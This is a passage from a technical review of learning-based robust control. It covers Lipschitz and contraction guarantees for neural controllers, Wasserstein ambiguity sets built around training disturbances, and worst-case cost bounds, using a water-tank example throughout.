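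The converse results show that, for linear plants and for nonlinear plants with full state measurement, the Youla form with a contracting and Lipschitz parameter covers every controller that makes the loop contracting and Lipschitz. The proof constructs the required parameter by running the given controller against a copy of the observer and subtracting the base command. The same coverage holds for nonlinear plants with partial measurements if the base controller is a fixed Lipschitz function of the observer's estimate and the observer has a standard form. But in that case the family also contains controllers whose loops have only the tube property. Training can produce one of these, so a designer who needs L must impose the small-gain condition or check the result separately.

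### What the Youla-REN experiments tested

Each of the three experiments by Barbara and colleagues pushes training towards an unstable controller. In one, the training objective penalises only control effort, with a heavy extra penalty for commands above a soft limit. Doing nothing minimises this objective, but the plant, which has three states, is unstable without control. Over ten random seeds, the Youla-REN reduced the objective well below the base controller's value and kept the loop stable. This is the only nonlinear plant in the three experiments, and because the sensors measure only two of its states, the theory guarantees only the tube property.

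Another experiment uses a classic linear problem whose optimal controller has almost no stability margin, so near-optimal and unstable policies can have nearly the same weights. The Youla-RENs converged smoothly to a near-optimal cost, while the cost of residual controllers built from RENs fluctuated and never came close to that level. Some residual policies had a lower cost than the base controller over the training horizon of 100 simulated seconds but became unstable in longer tests. The Youla structure rules out this slow instability, which a finite training run can miss.

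In the last experiment, the observer's model is wrong. The plant is a linearised cart with a pole whose mass lies anywhere between 0.14 and 0.35 kg, while the observer assumes 0.2 kg. This mismatch makes the prediction error depend on the correction even though the plant is linear, so Barbara and colleagues used the small-gain condition to set γ. The Youla design, with a filter that allows stronger responses at high frequencies, had γ = 1.7. A residual design under the same condition, with a less sensitive filter, was limited to γ = 0.15. When the scale of the filters is taken into account, the Youla controller could respond over 200 times as strongly as the residual one, and it reached a far lower cost.

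In tests eight times as long as the training horizon, the Youla-REN remained stable across the whole mass range and performed nearly as well as a time-invariant linear controller designed with the true mass. A residual controller with an LSTM, a popular recurrent network, performed well over most of the range but was unstable for light poles. These results support the claim of stability under disturbance and moderate model error. They do not include a value of L for any complete loop, so we cannot tell from them how large Lρ would be for a trained Youla-REN.

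### Performance boosting and finite gain

Performance boosting, a closely related method, also starts from a stabilised plant and trains a correction. Massai, Messina and colleagues (2026) explain in *Context-Enriched Performance Boosting via Operator Decomposition* that the method is based on internal model control. A copy of the plant's model reconstructs the disturbance from the measured state, as in the tank, and a trainable system turns the reconstruction into a correction. If the model is exact, this form covers all controllers that preserve stability. But stability here means only that disturbances with finite total size over time produce states and commands with finite total size, and the theory does not require the loop to be Lipschitz.

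Some versions go further and guarantee finite gain, but this is still too weak to give the bound Lρ. A pump that ignores any inflow below 1 and removes all of any inflow of 1 or more has a gain of 1, because its command never exceeds the inflow. But if every inflow is 0.99 in training and 1.00 in deployment, the W₁ distance is 0.01 and the average pumping jumps from 0 to 1. Moving the training inflow closer to 1 makes the ratio of the change in pumping to the W₁ distance arbitrarily large, so no finite L exists. Neural controllers are usually continuous and have a Lipschitz constant over a finite horizon, but finite gain does not limit its size.

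A finite gain does give a different bound. If c(w) ≤ g‖w‖, the expected cost in deployment is at most g times the average disturbance length in deployment, and a shift of W₁ distance ρ can raise that average by at most ρ. Hence

expected cost under D′ ≤ g (E‖w‖ + ρ),

where the expectation on the right is under D. Suppose that training disturbances have an average length of 10, that the training cost is 5, and that g and L are both 2. At ρ = 0.2, the finite-gain bound is 20.4 and the Lipschitz bound is 5.4. The finite-gain bound makes no use of the training cost, so it remains at 20 even when there is no shift at all.

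Extensions of performance boosting from 2025 and 2026 add capabilities but do not close this gap. Massai and colleagues let the controller use other information, such as the position of an obstacle. Their correction multiplies the output of a trainable stable system, which processes the reconstructed disturbance, by a trainable matrix of bounded size that may depend on anything. This preserves stability, because a bounded matrix cannot make a finite signal infinite, but it does not preserve a Lipschitz bound, because a small change in the matrix changes the correction by an amount that grows with the signal it multiplies.

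One test of the design used a simulated robot that had to pass through a moving gate and stop at a target. Over 4,096 test runs, the success rate was 28.20% without the extra information and 83.45% with it. Nearly every run ended at the target in both cases. The failures were collisions with the wall, which the stability guarantee does not rule out.

*Distributed Performance Boosting through Neural Control for Plug-and-Play Networks* (Saccani, Massai and Ferrari-Trecate, 2026) extends the method to networks whose units can join or leave. Each unit has its own REN and exchanges signals with its neighbours. The construction keeps the gain of the combined correction below a chosen value, whatever the weights. When a unit joins or leaves, only units whose connections change must adjust their gains. In a simulated electrical microgrid with five or six generating units, the trained layer reduced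 peak voltage deviations by 56% to 60% after a connection, a load change and a disconnection.

The guarantee also holds under some model error if the gain of the model error, the plant's gain plus 1, and the gain of the correction multiply to less than 1. With the correction gain of 25 used in the simulations, the product is about 0.008. Saccani and colleagues verified the gains used to calculate this product only for voltages within 10 volts of their targets.

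*Learning stabilising policies for constrained nonlinear systems* (Ravasio, Saccani and colleagues, 2025) addresses physical limits on commands and outputs. Its base controller makes the loop incrementally stable, which is close to what L requires, and keeps the state inside a known region as long as disturbances and corrections stay within set limits. With the trained correction added, the loop is guaranteed to be stable in the finite-total-size sense and to stay within the physical limits, but the paper gives no Lipschitz bound for it.

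Performance boosting can provide L when its parts meet stronger conditions. With full state measurement and an exact model, its structure matches the second row of the table above. If the base loop and the trainable system are both contracting and Lipschitz, the result of Barbara and colleagues applies and the complete loop is Lipschitz. A REN with a prescribed Lipschitz bound could meet the condition on the trainable system.

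### Certifying an ordinary network with interval bounds

A designer without a suitable base controller can instead train an ordinary network and prove that the resulting closed loop is contracting. The contraction condition must hold at every state in a region, so testing sample points is not enough. In *Learning certified neural network controllers using contraction and interval analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) use interval bounds to check the condition over a whole region at once. They train two networks together, one for the policy and one for the metric in which the loop should contract.

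In continuous time, the loop contracts if the symmetric part of a certain state-dependent matrix has no positive eigenvalue anywhere in the region. Software passes the range of possible states through the networks and the plant equations, and returns lower and upper limits for each entry of the matrix. The last step is to show that every matrix within those limits meets the condition. For n states, checking every combination of extreme entries would require testing 2^(n²) matrices, more than 10³⁰ when n = 10. A theorem by Rohn reduces the number to 2ⁿ, or 1,024, without losing accuracy.

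The interval limits are less exact, because the software treats repeated appearances of a variable as independent. For x between 0 and 1, it calculates that x − x lies between −1 and 1. Harapanahalli and colleagues reduce this error by rearranging the contraction condition. In their one-dimensional example, the usual formula gives a range of −5.75 to 1.5, which doesn't prove contraction, while the rearranged formula for the same quantity gives −5 to 0, which does.

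The test system was a simulated quadrotor with 10 states, and both networks had two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The certified region extends 10 units either side of the origin in each position coordinate and 5 in each velocity, with roll and pitch up to 22.5 degrees. Harapanahalli and colleagues divided it into 100 boxes, so a full check involves about 100,000 small matrices. Training took 644 seconds on a desktop computer with one graphics card. The same check could certify a finished network, but they included it in the training loss so that training tightens the bounds. Earlier work that they cite verified metrics after training with logic solvers, which can be difficult to scale to large systems. Their own check needs twice as many matrices per box for each additional state, or about a million per box for 20 states.

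The certificate's bound on sensitivity is large. The eigenvalues of the trained metric lie between 1 and 50, and the contraction rate is 0.1. In the continuous-time form of the bound for contracting systems, a constant disturbance of size d in the state equation can therefore open a gap of up to √50 · d/0.1, or about 71d. At d = 0.1 the limit is about 7, measured across all ten states, which is comparable to the size of the region.

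The certificate holds only inside the region, and Harapanahalli and colleagues do not prove that the quadrotor stays there. In some of their tests, it left the region and the controller brought it back. Using the certificate with a W₁ ambiguity set would require proving that the quadrotor stays inside, as well as the limit on disturbances that any local L needs.

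## Building a Wasserstein ambiguity set around the training disturbances

The bound depends on the radius ρ of the ambiguity set as well as on L. A value such as ρ = 0.2 is hard to interpret until the designer has chosen the set's centre, how to measure distance, and whether the set contains distributions of single disturbances or of whole trajectories.

### The centre

The usual centre is the empirical distribution D̂, which gives each of the n recorded trajectories probability 1/n. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, use it for decision problems in general, and Yang uses it for control. The designer knows D̂ exactly, so the expected cost at the centre is just the sample average. But the set must then reach from the sample all the way to deployment. By the triangle inequality,

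W₁(D̂, D′) ≤ W₁(D̂, D) + W₁(D, D′),

so a radius that covers the sampling error and the shift together is large enough.

In the tank example, a surge occurs with probability 0.1 under D and 0.3 under D′, so the two distributions are 0.2 apart. Eight training runs drawn from D contain no surge with probability 0.43. In that case, D̂ is 0.1 from D and 0.3 from D′. A designer who set the radius to 0.2, allowing for the shift but not for the sampling error, would leave D′ outside the set.

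The alternative is to centre the set on D itself, as Herceg and Antunes do, so that ρ covers only the shift and the finite-sample correction covers the sampling error. We cannot write this set down because D is unknown, but computing the bound requires only its radius. The advantage of the empirical centre is that, if D′ lies in the set, the bound holds for every policy at once, including one that the designer picked after looking at the data. With the set centred on D, the finite-sample correction has to allow for that choice.

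### One step or a whole run

A designer can describe uncertainty about the disturbance at a single step or about the whole disturbance trajectory. If the steps are independent and the law of each step's disturbance shifts by a W₂ distance of r, the law of a T-step trajectory shifts by r√T. This follows from pairing the old and new disturbances optimally at each step, independently of the other steps. The squared distance between the two trajectories is the sum of the squared differences at each step, so it averages Tr². Aolaritei, Lanzetti and Dörfler (2023) prove this rule in terms of squared distances in *Capture, Propagate, and Control Distributional Uncertainty*. An extra inflow of 0.1 at every step, as in the tank's wet season, shifts the trajectory law by 1 over 100 steps.

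Under W₁, a per-step shift of r can become a trajectory shift of almost rT over T steps if the change consists of rare, large disturbances, because these usually fall in different runs.

A trajectory-level set also covers changes that don't appear in any single step's distribution. Suppose that during training the inflow at each of two steps is independently +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability. In deployment, the second inflow always repeats the first, which is the kind of pattern the tank handles worst. Each step still has the same distribution, so the per-step shift is zero. But half of the probability has to move a distance of 1, from mixed pairs to matching ones, so the trajectory distribution has shifted by 0.5 in W₁.

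Yang's game against an adversary lies between the two. At every step, the adversary sees the history of the run and may choose a new distribution from a single-step ball, so disturbances can depend on the past. Yang notes that this gives the adversary more freedom than necessary, but also shows that, under some assumptions, the adversary's best strategy uses the same rule at every step. Every trajectory law that such an adversary can produce lies within r√T of the centre in W₂. The trajectory-level set with that radius is larger because it also allows the entire shift to fall on one step, which for r = 0.1 and T = 100 would change a single inflow by 1.

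### W₁, W₂ and physical limits

W₁ is never larger than W₂, so a W₁ set contains the W₂ set with the same centre and radius. They differ most on rare extremes. If the centre is a calm tank, a surge of size s can have probability up to ρ/s in a W₁ set of radius ρ, but only ρ²/s² in a W₂ set. For ρ = 0.2 and s = 10, these probabilities are 2% and 0.04%. W₁ suits problems where the cost is Lipschitz and the designer worries about rare, very large disturbances, while squared costs need W₂'s tighter limit on those disturbances.

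If physics limits the disturbances, the designer can keep only the distributions that respect the limit. When the tank's supply pipe cannot deliver more than 2 units per step, the designer need not guard against an inflow of 10. This restriction also provides the bound on disturbances that a local L requires. Aolaritei, Lanzetti and colleagues (2022), in *Distributional Uncertainty Propagation via Optimal Transport*, point out that a set with such limits covers every possible disturbance once its radius is large enough, as in classical robust control.

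### Sets based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, an f-divergence, works poorly for building an ambiguity set around recorded data. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn explain that every distribution in a Kullback–Leibler set around D̂ must give positive probability to each recorded sample. If disturbances vary continuously, the true law gives each point probability zero, so the set cannot contain it, whatever the radius or amount of data. Reversing the order of the two distributions does not help, because the set then contains only distributions that put all their probability on the recorded samples. Total variation, another f-divergence, is always finite, but it places every continuous law at the maximum distance from D̂.

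Distributions in a Kullback–Leibler set around the recorded samples can give recorded events different frequencies but cannot include new events. For the tank, tripling the frequency of surges from 0.1 to 0.3 gives a divergence of about 0.15, but tripling their size gives an infinite divergence if no recorded surge was that large. A Kullback–Leibler set may suit a system with a short, complete list of possible events, such as component failures. For wind, inflow or load, the deployment disturbances will almost never repeat the recorded values exactly, but a Wasserstein set can still contain their distribution.

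### Learning which directions count

Euclidean distance gives a unit change in any entry of w the same weight, even if the cost depends heavily on some entries and hardly at all on others. In *Distributionally Robust Control with End-to-End Statistically Guaranteed Metric Learning*, Wu, Ning and Shi (2025) replace ‖w − w′‖ with ‖Λ(w − w′)‖. They learn Λ, a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues, from control performance. The resulting metric is anisotropic, meaning that distance depends on direction.

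Training has two levels. At the inner level, Λ is fixed, and at each time step the controller solves a distributionally robust problem over a short horizon, applies the first command, and solves again from the new state. If the cost and constraints are piecewise linear, each problem is convex. The outer level adjusts Λ to reduce the average cost of runs from many random starting states, subject to a limit on constraint violations. The commands do not depend smoothly on Λ, so Wu and colleagues use generalised derivatives of the inner solution.

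Changing the metric could invalidate the statistical guarantee unless the radius changes too. Λ stretches any vector by at most a factor of σ_max, its largest eigenvalue, so any distribution within ρ of the centre in the ordinary metric is within σ_max ρ in the new one. Giving the new set radius σ_max ρ therefore ensures that it contains the true distribution with at least the original probability. The argument applies to all Λ simultaneously, so the guarantee still holds when Λ is learned from the same data.

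The same inequality shows that the learned set contains the ordinary one, so the worst-case cost of any given policy can only stay the same or rise. The learned set is therefore more conservative, although Wu and colleagues describe their policies as less conservative. Learning Λ changes how policies compare with each other, because it determines which sensitivities are penalised more heavily. For a cost that is linear in w with gradient g, the ordinary set adds ρ‖g‖ to the expected cost, and the learned set adds ρ σ_max ‖Λ⁻¹g‖. If Λ doubles the first entry of w and leaves the second alone, the added term is unchanged for a policy that is sensitive only to the first entry and twice as large for one that is sensitive only to the second.

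Wu and colleagues tested the method on a linear system with two states and on a problem of ordering stock under uncertain demand, each with 10 recorded disturbance sequences. The average costs were:

| Metric | Two-state system | Stock ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 862.8 | 808.5 |
| Learned from one starting state | 84.9 | 549.8 |
| Learned from a range of starting states | 46.2 | 397.9 |

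In the first test, the full method reduced the cost by 94.6%. Wu and colleagues give 90.2%, but that figure is for the version trained from one starting state. All three controllers violated the constraints in about 8% of runs, below the 10% limit. The test disturbances came from the same distribution as the training data, so these results are about learning from few samples, not distribution shift. The comparison also lacks an ordinary set with a tuned radius, so some of the improvement may come from the learned set's larger size rather than its shape.

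### How much data the radius needs

With an empirical centre, part of ρ has to cover the distance between D̂ and D. A concentration theorem by Fournier and Guillin bounds that distance. It assumes light tails, meaning that E[exp(‖w‖ᵃ)] is finite for some a > 1. Bounded and Gaussian disturbances meet this condition, but an exponential distribution, sometimes used to model rainfall, does not. Let d be the number of entries in w, with d ≠ 2. For n independent samples and any ε up to 1,

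P[W₁(D, D̂) ≥ ε] ≤ c₁ exp(−c₂ n ε^max(d, 2)),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. For ε above 1, a replaces max(d, 2) in the exponent. Setting the right-hand side equal to a chosen failure probability β and solving for ε gives the radius

ε = [ln(c₁/β) / (c₂ n)]^(1/max(d, 2)),

provided that n is large enough to make this at most 1. A set of this radius around D̂ contains D with probability at least 1 − β, so the worst-case cost over the set is an upper bound on the expected cost under D with the same probability. Any allowance for shift comes on top.

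In *Policy Learning for Perturbance-wise Linear Quadratic Control Problem*, Zhang, Zhang and Wu (2025) apply the theorem to linear systems with quadratic costs. They state it for W₂ with the same exponents, which cannot be right in low dimensions. For example, if a scalar disturbance equals 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, the observed frequency of 1s in 100 samples is typically off by about 0.03. The W₁ error is then about 0.03 and shrinks as 1/√n, but the W₂ error is √0.03, about 0.17, and shrinks only as n^(−1/4). For W₂, the exponent should be max(d, 4), with d ≠ 4, and a must exceed 2. Above four dimensions, the two metrics have the same rate.

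That rate is n^(−1/d), which is very slow for trajectories. The tank's disturbance trajectory over 13 steps has 14 entries, so halving the radius takes 2¹⁴, or about 16,000, times as much data. Over 100 steps, the factor exceeds 10³⁰.

The theorem's pessimism is warranted here, because a finite sample is far from a continuous distribution in high dimensions. Suppose D is uniform on the 14-dimensional unit cube and the designer has 1,000 trajectories. A ball of radius 0.6 in 14 dimensions has a volume of about 0.0005, so 1,000 such balls cover less than half of the cube. More than half of the probability therefore lies more than 0.6 away from every recorded trajectory, so W₁(D, D̂) is above 0.3 whichever trajectories the designer recorded.

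If the steps are independent and follow the same law, Aolaritei, Lanzetti and Dörfler show how to avoid most of this problem. The designer estimates the law of one step, which has far fewer dimensions, and converts the radius with the √T rule. For a one-dimensional disturbance, halving the W₂ radius then takes 16 times the data, regardless of the horizon. The centre becomes the law of all possible combinations of recorded steps, rather than the list of recorded trajectories. Five recorded values over 10 steps give almost 10 million combinations. The method also loses protection against dependence between steps, except for what the converted radius happens to cover.

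Centring the set on D is another way to avoid the dimension problem, because the separate sampling corrections covered later bound the error in the average cost rather than in the whole distribution.

### Choosing a radius without the theorem

The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the unknown law, and safe values for them tend to give a radius so large that the resulting policy performs poorly. Designers therefore usually choose the radius another way, which changes what the guarantee means.

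Designers often choose the radius by cross-validation. They hold out some of the recorded trajectories, train a policy at each of several radii on the rest, and keep the radius whose policy has the lowest cost on the held-out trajectories. This often finds a policy that performs well, but it doesn't guarantee that the set contains even D. It also gives no information about shift, because the held-out trajectories come from the same law as the others. Any certificate therefore needs separate support.

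A designer with records from several seasons, sites or machines can measure past shifts instead. The guarantee then depends on future shifts being no larger than those in the records. Measured distances also include sampling error, because even two samples from the same distribution are some distance apart. In high dimensions, this error can hide a real shift. On average, the distance between two samples is at least as large as the distance between their distributions, so measurements tend to overestimate the shift, which is the safer error, although a single measurement can be too low.

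Engineers can use judgement to set the radius by converting physical changes into distances. Suppose the tank's inflow could be up to 0.05 higher than in the training data at each of 13 steps. This shifts the trajectory law by at most 0.05 × √13, or 0.18. If a surge of size 3 might also occur in one otherwise calm run out of 50, this adds 3/50, or 0.06. By the triangle inequality, a radius of 0.24 covers both. The guarantee is then conditional on physical assumptions that other engineers can inspect and dispute.

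The designer can also start from an acceptable cost and calculate the radius. Suppose the expected cost of the tank over three steps must not exceed 0.5. With k = 0.5, the training cost is 0.13 and L is 1.74, so the bound stays within the limit for any shift up to (0.5 − 0.13)/1.74, or about 0.21. With k = 1, the largest allowed shift is 0.25. The designer then has to judge whether a shift of that size is plausible, which may be easier than naming the largest possible shift in advance.

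### Propagating the set through the dynamics

A designer may need to know the possible distributions of the state as well as the cost, for instance to keep the water below the rim of the tank. Aolaritei, Lanzetti and colleagues show how a linear map x = Aw transforms the whole ambiguity set. If the rows of A are linearly independent, the possible state distributions form another Wasserstein ambiguity set, with the same radius and with the old centre mapped through A as its centre. The distance between two states in this new set is the length of the smallest change in w that could have produced the difference between them. If the rows are dependent, the new set still contains every possible state distribution but may contain others.

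Feedback determines the size and shape of the new set. After 100 steps with an idle pump, the tank's level is its initial level plus all the inflows, so a trajectory radius of 0.2 allows the distribution of the level to shift by about 2. With a feedback gain of k = 0.5, the largest shift is 0.23, and with k = 1 it is 0.2. Adding a planned sequence of pump commands that does not depend on the measurements moves the set's centre without changing its size or shape. Aolaritei, Lanzetti and Dörfler describe this as a division of labour between the feedback gain and the planned commands.

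A simpler method would keep the ordinary distance and multiply the radius by the Lipschitz constant of the map. The resulting set contains every possible state distribution but can be much too large. Aolaritei, Lanzetti and colleagues give the example of a map that multiplies one coordinate by a large number and sets all the others to zero. With 10 coordinates and a factor of 10, the Lipschitz constant is 10. The true set has no uncertainty in the other nine coordinates, but the scaled set allows a shift of 10ρ in any of them.

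In a simulation, a linear system with two states had to reach a square target after 10 steps, and the designer had only five recorded noise trajectories. Commands planned for those five alone brought the system to the edge of the target under the recorded noise, but the system often missed the target under new noise. With exact propagation, the planned commands also reached the target under new noise, and their cost was 8.5% higher at the smaller of two radii and 14.9% higher at the larger. Scaling by the Lipschitz constant raised the cost by 29.3%. Moving the centre while leaving the radius and the distance unchanged made the problem infeasible. The noise enters this system at a tenth of its size, so an unscaled radius greatly overstates its effect.

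The bound Lρ avoids this loss if L is the Lipschitz constant of the complete map from disturbance to cost, as ‖M‖ is for linear systems. The loss returns if L is computed by multiplying separate constants for the map from disturbance to state and the map from state to cost. In the example with 10 coordinates, a cost equal to the second coordinate does not depend on the disturbance, so L for the complete map is zero, but the product of the separate constants is 10.

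Exact propagation is harder for nonlinear systems. Aolaritei, Lanzetti and colleagues can propagate an uncertain starting state exactly if every state has exactly one possible predecessor. If some states have none and the rest have one, their formula gives a set that contains every possible distribution but may also contain others. If new noise enters at every step, they have no exact formula and would need Lipschitz bounds again. *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance* (Figueiredo, Adams and colleagues, 2025) uses an approximation with a guaranteed error bound. It divides the space of outcomes into regions and moves all the probability in each region to one point. The average distance moved bounds the error of this step. For a uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 and four evenly spaced points, the W₁ error is 1/16.

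A computer can then apply the nonlinear function to each point exactly. If the function is piecewise Lipschitz, Figueiredo and colleagues can calculate a radius for a set around the resulting points that is guaranteed to contain the image of every distribution in the original set. Using more points, placed where most of the probability lies, brings the calculated set as close as desired to the one around the exact image of the centre. They apply the method repeatedly to follow a system over time, and their tests include a 10-dimensional nonlinear system.

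## The worst-case cost bound

The inequality "worst-case expected cost ≤ training cost + Lρ" can be proved in three short steps. It holds for every distribution D′ within radius ρ of the training distribution, so the bound is often far above the expected cost under a particular shift, even when another shift of the same size reaches it.

### The proof

Fix a policy whose rollout cost has Lipschitz constant L, and let D′ be any distribution with W₁(D, D′) ≤ ρ. Pair the two laws: draw w and w′ together so that w follows D and w′ follows D′. The difference in expected cost is then an average over pairs, and the Lipschitz inequality limits each pair:

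E[c(w′)] − E[c(w)] = E[c(w′) − c(w)] ≤ L E‖w′ − w‖.

This holds for every way of pairing the laws. The left side does not depend on the pairing, so we can choose the one that makes the right side smallest. The smallest average distance is W₁(D, D′) by definition, and therefore

expected cost under D′ ≤ expected cost under D + Lρ.

The argument requires the expected cost under D to be finite but assumes nothing else about the shape of either distribution. Disturbances may be correlated over time, and D′ may contain events that never occur under D. Swapping D and D′ shows that the expected cost also can't fall by more than Lρ.

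The Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality theorem states that W₁(D, D′) equals the largest difference in expectation, between D′ and D, of any function with Lipschitz constant 1. The proof above establishes the easier direction, that no such difference exceeds W₁(D, D′). The harder direction guarantees that some function reaches this value, but that function need not resemble the rollout cost, so the theorem alone does not show whether Lρ is tight for a given controller.

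### When the bound is exact

Kuhn and colleagues prove that if the cost is convex and disturbances can take any value, the worst-case expected cost over the W₁ set equals the training cost plus Lρ, so no smaller bound is correct. Their proof constructs distributions by moving a small share q of the probability a distance ρ/q in the direction in which the cost rises fastest. The average distance moved is ρ for every q.

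The cost ‖Mw‖ of a linear loop is convex. Let v be the unit vector that M stretches most, so that ‖Mv‖ = L, and add (ρ/q)v to the disturbance in a randomly chosen share q of runs. By the reverse triangle inequality, those runs cost on average at least Lρ/q minus the training cost. Averaging over all runs gives

expected cost ≥ training cost + Lρ − 2q × training cost.

The last term vanishes as q shrinks. For the tank with k = 0.5, T = 3 and ρ = 0.2, setting q = 0.01 gives one run in 100 an extra disturbance of length 20 and a cost of about 35. The expected cost is then within 0.003 of the 0.48 bound.

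Usually no single distribution reaches the bound exactly. In an example from Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, adapted here to the tank, inflow is always zero in training and the cost counts only inflow above 1, so c(w) = max(0, w − 1) and L = 1. An inflow of size s with probability ρ/s produces an expected cost of ρ − ρ/s. This approaches the bound ρ as s grows but never reaches it, because the cost of any inflow is less than its size.

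Physical limits can lower the worst-case cost. If the supply pipe in this example cannot deliver more than 2, the worst distribution within the radius has an inflow of exactly 2 with probability ρ/2. The expected cost is then ρ/2, half the bound.

For such cases there is an exact formula. In *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (2016), Blanchet and Murthy prove, under mild conditions, that the worst-case expected cost is the smallest value over λ ≥ 0 of

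λρ + E[ sup over w′ of { c(w′) − λ‖w′ − w‖ } ],

where w follows D and w′ ranges over all physically possible trajectories. The number λ acts as a price per unit of distance. At λ = L, no move gains more than it costs, so the supremum is c(w) and the formula returns training cost + Lρ. A lower price sometimes gives a smaller total. With the pipe limit, λ = 0.5 is enough to make every move unprofitable, and the formula gives ρ/2.

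The same reasoning helps with neural controllers, whose costs are rarely convex. Every pair in the proof has one member drawn from D, so L can be replaced by the largest ratio of cost change to distance among pairs that include a trajectory possible under D. A steep stretch of the cost function far from the training disturbances affects this ratio less than it affects L, because the change in cost is divided by the whole distance from a trajectory possible under D. However, the ratio is harder to compute than L and requires knowing which trajectories D can produce.

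### A small bias over 100 steps

In one example, a loop with one state, x(t+1) = a x(t) + w(t), starts at zero and runs for T = 100 steps. In deployment, every disturbance is larger by 0.01. The disturbance trajectory therefore moves by 0.01 × √100 = 0.1, and the W₁ distance between the original and deployment disturbance laws is also 0.1. For simplicity, the cost is the length of the state trajectory, without the control inputs. Its Lipschitz constant is at most 1/(1 − a), so the bound allows a rise of 0.2 when a = 0.5 and 1.0 when a = 0.9.

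Suppose there are no other disturbances. For a = 0.5, the state climbs to 0.02 within a few steps and stays there, and its trajectory has length 0.198. For a = 0.9, the state approaches 0.1 more slowly, and the length is 0.93. The bound is nearly exact in the first case and about 8% too high in the second. Part of that 8% comes from using the gain over an unlimited horizon, 1/(1 − a) = 10, when the exact constant over 100 steps is about 9.65. The rest arises because a constant push is not quite the most harmful disturbance of its length.

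If independent noise with standard deviation 0.05 is added to every step, in training and in deployment, the bias raises the expected length from about 0.57 to 0.61 for a = 0.5. The bias is the same size as before and moves the disturbances by the same distance, but it now adds only about 0.03. For a = 0.9, it adds about 0.3, compared with 0.93 without the noise.

The difference comes from how lengths combine. Without noise, the training trajectory is zero, so the whole effect of the bias appears as extra length. With noise, the trajectory already has a root-mean-square length of 0.576. The noise is as likely to push against the bias as with it, so on average the two contributions are at right angles and combine as in Pythagoras's theorem:

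√(0.576² + 0.198²) = 0.610.

When the bias is small compared with the noise, its effect on the length grows roughly with the square of the bias. Doubling the bias to 0.02 per step raises the length by about 0.12, nearly four times as much as before, but only doubles the allowed rise.

Pairing each noise trajectory with the same trajectory plus the bias gives a distance of exactly 0.1 for every pair, so measuring the shift adds no slack to the bound. The slack comes from the Lipschitz inequality, which allows the cost to rise by the maximum amount for every pair, whereas here it rises for some pairs and falls for others.

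Noise does not make the bound wrong or improvable at this radius, because other shifts of the same size do far more damage. Each row below describes a shift with a W₁ distance of 0.1 and the same average inflow, for a = 0.5 with the noise included:

| Share of runs with a bias | Bias per step in those runs | Rise in expected length |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 0.19 |
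| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.20 |

In the last row, the bias is so large that the noise hardly matters in the affected runs, and the rise is almost the full 0.2. A designer who is sure that any shift will be a small, steady bias can therefore expect a rise much smaller than Lρ. The W₁ radius does not capture that knowledge, so the bound stays at Lρ.

*Continuous-Time Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control* (Gim, Yang and Kim, 2026) proves that if the cost is linear in the disturbance, adding the same vector to every disturbance reaches the worst-case bound exactly. For nonlinear problems, the worst case can be much worse than any such uniform shift. In one of the paper's experiments, an analysis that considered only uniform shifts overestimated a system's worst-case speed of recovery by about 36%.

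### Quadratic costs

The squared cost ‖Mw‖² has an infinite worst case over an unrestricted W₁ set, so the shift has to be measured with W₂. The rare bias in the last row of the table has a W₁ distance of 0.1 but a W₂ distance of about 3.2, so a W₂ set of radius 0.1 excludes it.

The proof again compares pairs. Choose the pairing of w and w′ that is optimal for W₂ and write Mw′ = Mw + M(w′ − w). The root-mean-square length of a random vector obeys the triangle inequality, so

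√E‖Mw′‖² ≤ √E‖Mw‖² + √E‖M(w′ − w)‖² ≤ √E‖Mw‖² + ‖M‖ρ.

The root-mean-square cost therefore rises by at most ‖M‖ρ, where ρ is now a W₂ radius. Let J be the expected squared cost in training. Squaring both sides gives a worst case of at most

J + 2‖M‖ρ√J + ‖M‖²ρ².

The middle term dominates for small shifts and the last for large ones. The constant ‖M‖ is the same as in the W₁ bound, so a designer needs to compute it only once.

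The exact worst case is also computable. The expected squared cost depends on the disturbance law only through its second-moment matrix Σ = E[wwᵀ]. Nietert and Kuhn (2026), in *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, show that the second-moment matrices available within a W₂ set of radius ρ are exactly those of the form

(Σ^½ + Δ)(Σ^½ + Δ)ᵀ,

where the squared entries of the matrix Δ add up to at most ρ². This turns a search over all distributions into a search over matrices. From their duality result, the worst-case expected squared cost is the smallest value, over numbers η > ‖M‖², of

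η ρ² + η tr[(ηI − MMᵀ)⁻¹ MΣMᵀ].

Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The formula has only one unknown, so the calculation is easy even for long horizons.

For the noisy loop with a = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1, the root-mean-square length is 0.58 in training. It rises to 0.61 under the constant bias and to about 0.73 in the exact worst case, while the simple bound is 0.78. The most harmful shift changes the noise in every run instead of adding rare extremes. It makes the slowest fluctuations about 50% larger and the fastest only about 4% larger, because the loop amplifies slow disturbances most. The simple bound is too high because it is calculated as if all the training noise lay in the single direction that M stretches most.

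*A Distributionally Robust Approach to Regret Optimal Control using the Wasserstein Distance* (2023) gives conditions under which the worst case of a general quadratic cost can be written as a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that standard solvers can solve.

### The probability of failure

A designer often wants to limit the probability of a failure, such as water reaching the rim of the tank. This probability is the expected value of an indicator cost, which is 1 for runs that fail and 0 for all others. The cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the rim, so it has no Lipschitz constant. If the water peaks just below the rim in every training run, a tiny shift in the distribution can raise the failure probability from 0 to 1.

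A safety margin lets us replace the jump in the failure cost with a Lipschitz ramp. Let h(w) be a number that is positive when the run is safe and zero or negative when it fails, and suppose that h has Lipschitz constant L_h. For the tank, h can be the distance between the rim and the highest level reached. Choose a width m > 0, and let the ramp equal 1 when h ≤ 0, fall linearly to 0 at h = m, and stay 0 beyond that. The ramp's slope is at most 1/m in magnitude, so it has Lipschitz constant L_h/m as a function of w, and the W₁ bound applies.

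The ramp is never below the failure indicator. It is also never above the indicator of the event h < m, which includes near misses as well as failures. Hence

P(failure under D′) ≤ E[ramp under D] + L_h ρ/m ≤ P(h < m under D) + L_h ρ/m.

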